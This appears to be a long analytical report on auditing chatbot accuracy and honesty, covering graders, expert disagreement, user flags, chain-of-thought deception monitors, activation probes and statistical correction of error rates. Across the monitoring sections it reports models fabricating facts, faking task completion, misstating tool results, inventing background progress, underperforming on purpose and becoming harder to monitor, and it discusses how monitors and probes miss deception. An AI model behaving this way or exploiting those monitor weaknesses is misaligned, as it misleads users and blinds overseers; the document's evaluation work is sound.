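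Some claims about the user are easy to check, though, because the evidence is in the transcript. If the chatbot had written "since you mentioned that his kidneys are healthy", a grader could see that the daughter had not said this. Anthropic tests for similar errors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, separates factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, which concern the material the model received. A grader that only searches the web would miss input hallucinations.

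A verdict can also depend on when and where the user asked. A chatbot that said in March that a medicine was available was right, even if the manufacturer withdrew it in May and the auditor checks in June. Web search tends to find the current answer, so the grader would mark this true claim false. It could also mark a false claim true if the claim was false in March but had become true by June. Auditors can avoid these errors by grading within days of the conversation or saving the relevant pages at the time.

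Claims that depend on place are hard to check because users often don't mention where they live. "Women should begin routine mammograms at 50" roughly fits the English screening programme, but the American recommendation is 40. Chatbots have trouble with this too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 5.5% lower than its predecessor on health conversations where the local context may matter but isn't obvious. A language model used as a grader may well overlook local context too.

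Mammograms also illustrate disagreement among experts. English and American authorities have looked at much the same evidence and recommend different starting ages, so the claim that screening should start at 50 is neither clearly true nor clearly false. A grader would mark it "unsure", but could give a definite verdict on an attributed version, such as "England's screening programme begins at about 50". If unsure claims don't count as errors, chatbots that state contested positions as fact have an advantage over those that carefully attribute them.

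A grader can leave out opinions and fiction, but has to tell opinions from factual claims thousands of times. Calling a hot drink the nicest thing for a cold is an opinion, while "a hot drink will shorten his cold" is a factual claim in the same friendly tone. OpenAI's instructions exclude imaginative writing such as stories and poems. This is usually reasonable, but fiction can also teach people false information. If a nursing tutor asks for a realistic ward scene to use in class, and the fictional doctor orders ten times the normal dose, the students may still learn the error.

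When OpenAI tested models without web access, it also told the grader to ignore claims that no reliable information about a topic exists online, even if they were false. This is fair to a model that cannot search the web, but a patient who is wrongly told that there is no reliable information about her condition is still misinformed.

An answer can harm the patient even when every claim in it is true. Suppose the chatbot had responded to the neighbour's suggestion by saying only that people should take ibuprofen with food. A claim-by-claim audit would find no error in this standard advice, but the answer accepts the neighbour's false premise. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking on false premises with AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. The model abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. An auditor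 could have the grader list what an answer assumes as well as what it states, but would then have to decide how much a reader infers, and graders will disagree about that more than about drug doses.

Omissions are a worse problem for claim-checking, because there is no sentence to check. For example, the chatbot never asked how strong the sachets were. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for missing context much less often than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. A rubric like HealthBench's can catch such gaps, but it favors longer answers because each extra claim is another chance to score a point, whereas under claim-checking it is another chance of an error. OpenAI now corrects for HealthBench's bias toward length by deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. For the health certificate, using both methods on the same answers would make it hard for a chatbot to do well by saying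 either too little or too much.

All these cases end up as "unsure" or outside the count, so an auditor should publish how many there are. If 0.8% of claims are false and the grader is unsure about another 3%, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.8%, even if every definite verdict is right. A developer who wants to certify "fewer than 1%" would have to show that almost all the unsure claims are true, or limit the certificate to claims that a grader can settle. A limited certificate is not misleading as long as the developer reports what share of claims it leaves out.

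The most worrying errors are those the grader mistakes for facts. A grader from the same company as the chatbot may have learned the same falsehoods from the same training data. In OpenAI's public tests, o3 graded answers by several OpenAI models, including its own. It found over five times as many errors in its own answers as in gpt-5-thinking's, so it was hardly favoring its own answers, but it could not report mistakes that it took for facts. If 3% of a chatbot's claims were false and the grader marked 70% of those as correct, the audit would measure an error rate of only 0.9%.

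Web access helps with this, because the grader has to find a page that supports its verdict. But if the chatbot can also browse, both may consult the same health site. If that site gives the wrong dose, the grader will confirm the error and cite the site as evidence. An auditor could reduce the risk by using a grader from a different developer and blocking the pages that the chatbot read. Blocking is feasible, since OpenAI already blocks selected websites when it tests models on laboratory protocols. These steps won't help when a second site has copied the wrong dose from the first.

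## Judgements by experts and reports by users

A pharmacist might catch a wrong dose without looking it up. Expert judgements are the usual ground truth for checking an automated grader, but experts are expensive and often disagree. Users cost nothing and see every answer, but they usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice when it is wrong.

### How often experts agree

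The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, for which physicians judged whether chatbot answers met written criteria on matters such as emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had only two graders. About 70% of the criteria concerned what a good answer should do, so this figure may overstate how often physicians disagree about facts.

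Experts seem to agree a little more when asked only whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short answers to flashcard questions using a reference answer. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average.

Raw agreement is a poor guide when errors are rare, as they should be in the answers a certifier reads. Suppose two doctors each mark 20 of 1,000 claims false, and only 10 of those claims are the same. They agree on 98% of all the claims, but on only a third of the 30 that either of them marked false. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

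κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person says "false". Here *p*<sub>e</sub> is about 96.1%, so κ is only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Published values are not much higher. The German physicians averaged 0.61. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had two experts grade chatbot answers on 101 law and finance tasks and found a κ of 0.59. Non-expert users' questions make up 47% of the benchmark's legal prompts and 26% of its finance prompts, so it is closer to consumer use than a law exam is. In a separate check, experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the grading criteria, which suggests that they mostly accepted the criteria but differed over whether an answer met them.

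Agreement was far worse in mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 0.40 is the usual minimum, and the psychiatrists diverged most on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach to patients that conflicted with the others'. If one psychiatrist rates an answer's safety 2 out of 5 and another rates it 5, the average of 3.5 represents neither view. But these ratings covered quality and safety, and psychiatrists who disagree about how directive a chatbot should be may still agree on factual matters such as the maximum dose of a drug. A truthfulness audit should ask its experts about those separately.

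Some studies cannot report agreement between experts because only one expert judged each answer. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) evaluated four chatbots' 2024 answers to 222 questions of the kind that patients type into search engines. One physician judged all four answers to each question, without knowing which chatbot had written them. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. This design is fair for ranking the chatbots, but it cannot show how much the rates would change with different physicians.

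### Settling disagreements

A certifier should first find out why its experts disagree. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% where medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Replacing a few harsh graders would not have helped much, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

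Missing information is therefore the most promising problem to fix, although it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A certifier can show experts the whole conversation instead of a single claim, and let them answer "cannot tell from this conversation". That option matters more with de-identified conversations, because the developer may have removed the detail that an expert needs.

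Another expert usually settles the disagreements that remain, a step called adjudication. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) fully describes one such process, for 500 questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer. The experts agreed directly on 326 answers, an adjudicator settled another 143, and the researchers excluded 31 because of abstentions.

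Adjudication can look more conclusive than it is. In the German study, a tenth physician settled 91.6% of the 2,770 verdicts that the initial pairs had left unresolved. The rate is high mostly because a third vote always breaks a split between "correct" and "incorrect" unless the third person abstains. An adjudicator who has to read both experts' reasons and cite a source for the decision would give a certifier better evidence than a third vote.

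Later events can also settle a question. For *SymptomAI* (2026), clinicians read real users' conversations about their symptoms, with the chatbot's suggested diagnoses blacked out. They made their own assessment before seeing the diagnosis that the user reported getting from a health professional, which kept hindsight out of that assessment. However, the method works only for users who saw a professional and reported back, and the professional may have been wrong.

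Some claims should keep the label "unsettled". *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a test for clinicians' use of chatbots, with medical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. For only nine did the guideline report a lack of consensus or evidence. An "unsettled" label should therefore require a written source, such as a guideline that describes the question as open or two authorities that conflict. Otherwise the label will end up covering ordinary mistakes by experts. Even so, nine in 985 is about 0.9%, and a similar share of unsettled claims in a chatbot's answers would nearly equal the 1% limit in the health certificate.

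Finally, a certifier can report a range of error rates. Suppose three doctors read each of 1,000 claims. All three call five claims false, exactly two call another three false, and only one calls a further 12 false. The error rate is 0.5% if all three doctors must call a claim false for it to count, 0.8% if a majority must, and 2.0% if one is enough. The developer meets its limit under the majority rule, but the certificate should state that rule and include the other two rates. The certifier should choose the rule in advance.

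### Experts as a check on graders

Experts cannot read millions of answers, so an audit makes better use of their verdicts by testing an automated grader against them. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), which used questions about health records, an automated judge matched the majority verdict of three physicians on 96.2% of items, with a κ of 0.91, compared with only 0.57 among the physicians themselves.

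This doesn't make the judge better than a doctor, because a majority vote is steadier than any one of its members and so easier to match. Philipp and colleagues made a fairer comparison by scoring each physician against the other nine. The physicians averaged a κ of 0.709, and the best automated grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the full panel. An audit could reasonably use a grader that good, but the overall figure can hide weaker agreement on the errors an audit most needs to catch. In the health-records study, agreement with the physicians was 100% on correct answers but only 73% on hallucinations.

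Model graders also rarely abstain. Seven of the nine abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never did, whereas the German physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. An auditor who relies on a grader's "unsure" verdicts may therefore miss many claims that a doctor would decline to judge. In the same experiment, four of five models rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than graders from other model families did, which supports using a grader from another developer.

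Experts should record their verdicts before they see the grader's, as three clinicians did for *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in adolescents' mental health conversations. More than one expert should judge some of the items, because a figure such as the 75% agreement between people and GPT-5's grader is hard to interpret without knowing how often the people agree with one another. A random sample alone would waste much of the experts' time, because 500 claims with a 1% error rate contain only about five errors. Experts can also read extra claims that the grader marked false or doubtful, as long as the auditor weights the results when using them to correct the overall rate.

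### Errors that users flag

Users have pointed out many errors to OpenAI, which reuses the flagged conversations to test new models such as GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. For Astra, OpenAI counted repeats of the flagged error separately from errors of any kind. Suppose a user flagged a chatbot for saying that a vaccine needs two doses when it needs one. If the new model gets the number of doses right but the minimum age wrong, it has made an error without repeating the flagged one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at very low reasoning settings.

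The repeat rate is a valid measure of failure only if the user was right. If the vaccine does need two doses, a model that correctly repeats this will appear to have failed unless someone checks the user's flag first.

Neither measure shows how common errors are, because the set contains only conversations that users complained about. This selection can also distort comparisons between models. Some errors happen by chance, so even the model that made them would probably avoid a few on a second attempt. If many of the complaints came from one model's users, the set will be unusually hard for that model, and a successor could look better without being more accurate in general.

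Nor can an auditor work backwards from the number of flags without knowing what share of errors users report. That share surely varies with the kind of error. The daughter whose chatbot said that ibuprofen would not interact with lisinopril has no reason to flag the answer, since her neighbour said much the same. A man who learns, correctly, that antibiotics won't cure his cold may flag it in annoyance. Here is an invented example with 10,000 answers:

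| Kind of answer | Number | Share that users flag | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and noticeably so | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Wrong but believable | 200 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Correct but unwelcome | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Correct and welcome | 9,200 | 0% | 0 |

Ten of the 21 flags are mistaken. Checking the flags would remove these ten, but only one of the remaining 11 would be for a believable error, even though two-thirds of all the errors are believable.

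Now suppose a new model makes 50 noticeable errors and 250 believable ones. It is wrong as often as before, but the expected number of confirmed flags falls from 11 to about six. A developer that trained its models to avoid flags could cause this change unintentionally, and its users would be worse off because they would catch fewer errors.

Evidence from legal advice suggests that many users can't tell when a chatbot's advice is false. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used a chatbot for a real legal problem. Only 17.3% described checking the advice, for example against an official source or another chatbot. Others may have checked without mentioning it, and people who post on Reddit may not be typical. But Owens and colleagues argue that these users lacked the legal expertise to judge whether the advice was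 correct, which was why they had asked a chatbot. They could judge whether it looked like something a lawyer would write, but believable false advice looks that way too.

The worst errors may go unreported even after they cause harm. Draelos and colleagues point out that after a catastrophe, nobody is likely to go through the patient's chatbot history. If the father in the earlier example went into hospital with damaged kidneys, his doctors might ask about ibuprofen, but probably not who recommended it.

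### Conversations that turn sour

Most dissatisfied users never press a feedback button, but their messages often show that something is wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for these signs. Reasoning models read past conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for places where the user's mood worsens. The models assess whether ChatGPT caused the change, rate the fault's severity from 0 to 7 and group similar cases. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

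In one case, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT, relying on outdated sources, confidently described a different earthquake and stood by its answer when the user objected. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. The search also found faults that users did not seem to have noticed.

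This looks useful for finding faults. The judges reproduced known differences between models without being given a list of faults to look for. For example, they found fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In a separate test against human experts' labels, GPT-5 rated severity more accurately than the older o3 and o1.

But even if violations are twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsens, most still occur in other conversations. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest, the search will cover only 18% of the conversations with violations. Many violations are also not falsehoods. One of Sheahan's examples, a borderline case, is a chatbot that ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of help. A judge that sees an angry user may also be quicker to blame the chatbot. An auditor could test for this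 by hiding the user's later messages from a second judge, though that judge would then miss some faults. In one conversation, for example, ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted whole rows of a user's data, and the misunderstanding became clear only when the user complained.

Users are most valuable in cases like these because they know things an expert couldn't learn from the transcript. They felt the earthquake, or opened the spreadsheet and found it empty. A certifier can use their complaints to decide what to look for, then measure how common the fault is in a random sample. After the earthquake complaint, for example, it could sample questions about events from the past day, whether or not the users were unhappy. Experts could then check enough answers to show whether the grader can spot a stale source.

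## Evidence of deception from a model's reasoning

An expert who finds a false claim in an answer shows that the chatbot was wrong, but not that it was dishonest. Suppose the chatbot that advised the daughter on her father's painkillers had also said that it checked paracetamol and ibuprofen in the manufacturers' leaflets. That claim is about what the model did, so she can't check it with a pharmacist or on a website. If the model never opened a leaflet, it misled her about how much she can trust the answer, even the parts that were right.

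Developers look for evidence of deception with a monitor, usually another language model, which reads the conversation, the chain of thought, the record of tool calls and the final answer. The tool record shows which searches the model ran, which pages it opened and what came back. If it showed only a failed request for the ibuprofen leaflet, that would prove the model's claim to have checked the leaflet was false. If the model had also written in its chain of thought that it couldn't open the leaflet but would say it had, because the daughter wanted reassurance, that would show it misled her knowingly. But if the model had opened a pharmacy's page and called it the leaflet in its reasoning, the monitor should treat the claim as a mistake.

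The monitor needs the answer as well as the reasoning, because the reasoning can look honest when the answer is not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes tests in which the model's tools failed. In its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the failure and often treated it as temporary or planned to disclose it, but its final answer could still present unverified work as finished.

### The GPT-5 measurement

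Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's answers and about 2.1% of answers from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

The flagged answers ranged from fairly minor to more worrying. OpenAI already knew that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, reported unfinished tasks as complete or invented past experiences. When a second classifier sorted the flagged answers by type, gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 on every type but one. The exception was deciding not to cite sources when its standing instructions required them, which few users would call lying. In many of those cases, there were no relevant sources to cite.

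Training probably contributed to the improvement. OpenAI had given gpt-5-thinking tasks that it could not complete, for example because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded it for admitting this. In staged tests of the same kind, the deception rate fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for gpt-5-thinking with broken browsing tools, and from 47% to 17% in coding tasks. The rate in production traffic fell proportionally less, by a little over half, but this is a better measure of what users gained.

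OpenAI tested the monitor on a separate internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. It estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (precision) and that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive cases (recall). Both figures may differ in production, where deception may be rarer and harder to spot. Recall also covers only deception that someone had already identified. If the people who labelled the set also relied on the chain of thought, they would have missed the same cases as the monitor when the deception didn't show there.

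The GPT-5 figures also show that this evidence reveals little about accuracy. In OpenAI's separate fact-checking test, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers contained a major factual error (the match with o3's deception rate is a coincidence). The monitor flagged 2.1% of the model's answers for deception of any kind. If the two samples were alike, more than half of the answers with major errors drew no flag, even if every flagged answer contained such an error, which is unlikely. Most of those errors were presumably honest mistakes. For the health certificate, reading the model's reasoning therefore can't replace checking its claims.

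Behaviour labelled "deceptive" can also be closer to excessive zeal. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had a much lower deception rate than GPT-5.1 in production, but a higher one on impossible coding tasks (25.6%, compared with 17.6%). In some of these, the task didn't match the code the model was given, and GPT-5.2 tried to write the whole missing program from scratch. OpenAI considered this arguably benign because the model was making a good-faith effort and not falsely claiming success.

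### The categories OpenAI tracks

A single deception rate hides such differences, so separate categories are more useful. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader, with its own instructions for each category, and had it label only the last answer in each conversation. They measured these rates in production:

| Category | What the model does | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers |
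|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true although its reasoning indicates that it isn't | 268 | 322 |
| Misrepresented completion | Claims to have finished the task or answered the question when it hasn't | 256 | 259 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents results | 65 | 207 |
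| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had searched | 11 | 35 |

The GPT-5.4 sample came from about 700,000 conversations in March 2026. Fabricated facts, the most common fault, appeared in about 1 in 310 answers. Lying about tools and calculator hacking both became about three times as common between the two models, while the other rates changed much less. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. By July, OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, made by replaying past conversations, contained no cases of it.

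The largest number in the table, 322 for fabricated facts, is one of the less reliable. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for this category has lower precision, so some of the 322 may be false alarms. When OpenAI registered its study, it also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74, and it corrected this to 268 only during the analysis. Anyone who saw only the registered figure would have thought that GPT-5.4 fabricated facts more than four times as often as GPT-5.2.

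The GPT-5.4 rates add up to 1.07%, though the combined share of answers is lower if some fall into several categories. The difference between this total and the 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking doesn't show that deception has halved, because the earlier monitor counted other things, such as missing citations, and the later graders used narrower definitions. The traffic also differed, since Williams and colleagues left out some types of conversations, including those with attachments.

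OpenAI measured GPT-5.2 both ways, and the results show how much such differences can matter. Its December figure, from tests on live traffic before release, was 1.6%. The GPT-5.2 rates in the table add up to 0.84%, or 0.91% with two smaller categories, false claims of working in the background and of first-hand experience. The reported rate for the same model was thus more than two-fifths lower with a different method and sample. A certificate that reports a fall in deception has to use the same categories, graders and kind of traffic for both models.

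### What an auditor can check without the reasoning

An auditor who has the tool record but not the chain of thought can still check what a model says about its own actions. The auditor lists each of these statements in an answer, such as "I searched the NHS website" or "all the tests pass", and looks for a matching entry in the record. If the model never sent the search, or the tests failed, the statement is false whatever the model believed, so the auditor can treat this part of honesty as a question of truthfulness.

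An auditor can readily detect lying about tools and calculator hacking by comparing the model's answer with its record of tool calls. For calculator hacking, the record would show a calculation such as "187 × 4" where the answer implies a search. These two behaviors increased most sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and an auditor could have confirmed both increases without reading any reasoning. Other claims are obviously implausible, such as a chatbot's claim that it has eaten at a restaurant.

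Misrepresented completion is harder to detect when the output doesn't show the work. If a user asks for a translation of 40 clauses and gets 31, anyone can count them. But if the model says it verified a calculation, an auditor has to know what it ran. In one case inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when its script had only assigned the known target value. The code alone proved the statement false, but it could not have shown that the model knew it had not done the work, which the monitor also reported.

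Auditors mostly need a model's reasoning to identify fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. Suppose two chatbots each write "the clinic opens at eight" without using a tool. One remembers it and has good reason to be confident, while the other is guessing. A fact-checker who finds that the clinic opens at nine still can't tell which one guessed. These two categories make up about 53% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 total, and an auditor who couldn't see the reasoning would have little direct evidence for them. However, OpenAI's graders still gave useful estimates without the chain of thought in an experiment on public conversations.

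Intent is also hard to establish from actions alone. OpenAI notes in its GPT-6 Astra card that honest mistakes can be difficult to distinguish from strategic misbehaviour without the model's reasoning. The distinction matters a lot to researchers studying whether models scheme, but less to a user whose model has just told them that failing tests pass.

Some misleading reports contain no false statement. In its summary of the GPT-6.2 tests, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. Here too, an auditor can check the tool record for error messages that the final answer never mentions, but deciding which of them the user needed to know about still takes judgement.

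Whether a model accurately reports its own actions now affects whether OpenAI releases it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped a launch planned for October. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it also tended to exceed its authorised tasks.

### When the reasoning reveals less

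A monitor can detect a knowing falsehood from the chain of thought only if the model writes something there that reveals it. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to obscure their intent. Models without a chain of thought may deceive users just as often, but this method can't measure their deception.

In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to GPT-5.2's safety document reporting somewhat lower monitorability than for GPT-5, meaning that a monitor could infer less about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. In some tests of deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.2 wrote that it should not use a hint, yet the hint made it more likely to choose a wrong answer. OpenAI's inspection suggested that these were real failures of monitoring. In another test, the apparent decline in monitorability may have come largely from how OpenAI scored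 the answers.

Monitors generally do better when the chain of thought is longer. This makes ordinary use harder to audit, because most of it happens at low reasoning settings, where models tend to write shorter chains of thought. An audit that sampled only long reasoning would have better evidence, but the answers it covered would be less typical.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes a fall in the reported deception rate hard to interpret. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are deceptive and the monitor catches 84% of them. Ignoring false alarms, the reported rate is 0.84%. If the next version deceives just as often but the monitor catches only 42% of its deceptive answers, the reported rate halves to 0.42%. A certificate based on that rate would reward the developer for a model that had become harder to monitor.

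A certifier should therefore ask for a new estimate of recall with every version, using answers that can be proved false without relying on the reasoning. For example, an auditor could use tool records to find answers that falsely claim a search, then measure how often the reasoning shows that the model knew it had not searched. A fall in that share would be a warning, though it could also mean that more of the false claims were honest mistakes. The certifier should also ask whether the developer trained the model against the monitor, since that could teach it to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. The certificate should report the share of answers in which the monitor found evidence of deception, without claiming that the model deceived users only that often.

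### Reading internal activations

OpenAI says it might supplement or replace reading the chain of thought with two other methods. One is confessions, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. The other is monitoring internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Activations offer the more independent check, because a confession is still the model's own account.

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations from examples labelled honest or deceptive. A simple linear probe computes a score for each piece of text,

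*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the model and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A high score means that the activations resemble those in the deceptive examples.

Probes for deception work well only if different lies have something in common inside the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats that as an open question. It argues that the one reliable common feature in models of the time was that they stated their intent when they deceived strategically, but a text monitor can already use that. The case for probes is strongest where models stop stating their intent.

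Probes have often performed poorly across different kinds of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that a standard type of probe did badly on varied deception datasets, and recommends probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. It also notes that developers would want to separate worrying behaviour from harmless role-play. A probe that flags every character who lies in a user's fiction would be close to useless on production traffic. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that standard detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie, which is when an auditor most needs help.

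A probe may also detect something other than deception. The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) detected whether a model had been prompted to deceive, not whether it had done so, so they could flag a correct answer. Few ordinary users tell a chatbot to deceive them, so success on such prompts is weak evidence that a probe would catch a model falsely claiming to have run a search. Some probes also failed after trivial changes in style, although training on four extra styles improved their performance on unfamiliar ones.

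More recent work is closer to what an audit needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) studies misleading reports by models that use tools, and defines separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on an unusually diverse set of falsehoods caught deception that models had not stated in their reasoning. Its tests included long records of sabotage and models that lied about a hidden goal, a setting where an earlier study had found probes ineffective. Direct comparisons with text monitors gave mixed results. Probes matched or beat the monitors on several tasks, but access to a model's internals did not improve an automated auditing agent's performance.

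OpenAI already runs such classifiers on live traffic for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra to stop unsafe answers in sensitive domains, but most of the evidence that they can detect lies comes from staged examples. For now, a probe would be most useful as a check on the text monitor. The developer could run both on the same conversations, and an auditor could read a sample of the answers that only the probe flagged. If the tool records showed that many of those answers were false, the text monitor's rate would be too low.

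## From imperfect labels to an error rate with known uncertainty

The deception rates that OpenAI has published for production traffic are shares of answers that a grader flagged. Williams and colleagues describe theirs as the outputs of fixed grading instructions that OpenAI had validated but that may be imperfect. The grader flags some answers that aren't deceptive and misses some that are, so the true rate may be higher or lower than the published one. A certifier has to estimate the true rate and how far off that estimate could be.

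### Correcting the flagged rate

A simple correction needs two facts about the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that it flags, which OpenAI calls recall. Its specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The flagged rate is then

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

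Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models.

OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and had an estimated sensitivity of 84%. The result depends almost entirely on its specificity, for which these are three guesses:

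| Specificity | Corrected deception rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.9% | 77% |
| 99% | 1.3% | 53% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 5% |

At a specificity of 97.9%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. Because nearly all the answers are sound, each percentage point of specificity lost adds almost a full point of false alarms. Sensitivity matters far less, since raising it from 84% to 94% would lower the estimated error rate in the middle row only from 1.3% to 1.2%.

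The rates for single categories of deception are even lower, so grading errors can distort them more easily. The graders found fabricated facts in about one in 310 of GPT-5.4's answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one sound answer in 310 would produce that rate even if the model had fabricated nothing.

OpenAI also estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, but this share, called precision, depends on how common the fault is. A grader with 84% sensitivity and 99% specificity has 99% precision on a test set in which half the answers are faulty, but only 46% on traffic in which 1% are faulty. If half of OpenAI's test set had been deceptive, 81% precision would mean that the monitor flagged about 20% of the honest conversations in it. The monitor flagged only 2.1% of live answers, so either much less than half of the test set was deceptive or its honest conversations looked unusually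 suspicious. A certifier should therefore measure specificity on ordinary traffic.

This takes a lot of labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the terms used here is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² · *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*² · *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

Here *f* is the flagged rate among *n* machine-graded answers, *r* is the true rate, and *Se* and *Sp* are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which experts measured by labelling *m*<sub>0</sub> sound answers and *m*<sub>1</sub> faulty ones. Suppose *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1,000, *m*<sub>1</sub> is 100, and the measured specificity is 99%. Even with unlimited machine grading, the 95% interval around the 1.3% estimate would run from about 0.6% to 2.1%. Nearly all of that width comes from the specificity term, so further labels should go mostly to sound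 answers.

With fewer labels, the correction can fail. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The classifier was right on 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, so the study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below 3.2%. By that rule, a chatbot with a flagged rate of 2.1% would get a corrected error rate of zero. But 91 out of 94 is compatible with a true specificity from about 91% to 99%, so a zero means only that the grader was too inaccurate, or its accuracy too uncertain, to estimate the rate.

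A grader's sensitivity and specificity can differ between models, so reusing figures measured on one model can bias the corrected error rate for another. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so when that value is small, it magnifies any mismatch between the reused figures and the true ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that, on biology exam questions, one grader's value was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, sharing a calibration between models led to a confident finding that the better model was worse.

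Grader scores need correction even when the grader agrees closely with experts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons based on uncorrected grader scores. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was almost perfect.

A certificate also needs a pass mark. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) assume that a model's error rate exceeds the limit and certify the model only if the data reject that assumption. Suppose the limit is 1% of claims, and the grader flags 84% of false claims and wrongly flags 0.5% of true ones. It would flag 1.34% of the claims made by a chatbot exactly at the limit. If the grader has labelled 100,000 claims, and experts have measured its accuracy on 2,000 true claims and 100 false ones, allowing for chance lowers the pass mark to about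 1.06% of claims flagged. To pass, the chatbot would need an estimated error rate below about 0.68%.

Using the grader this way can be worse than ignoring it. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test beats one that uses only the experts' labels. If a chatbot's true error rate is 0.8% and the limit is 1%, a grader with 84% sensitivity meets that condition only if its specificity is above about 99.6%.

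### Letting a few expert labels correct the average

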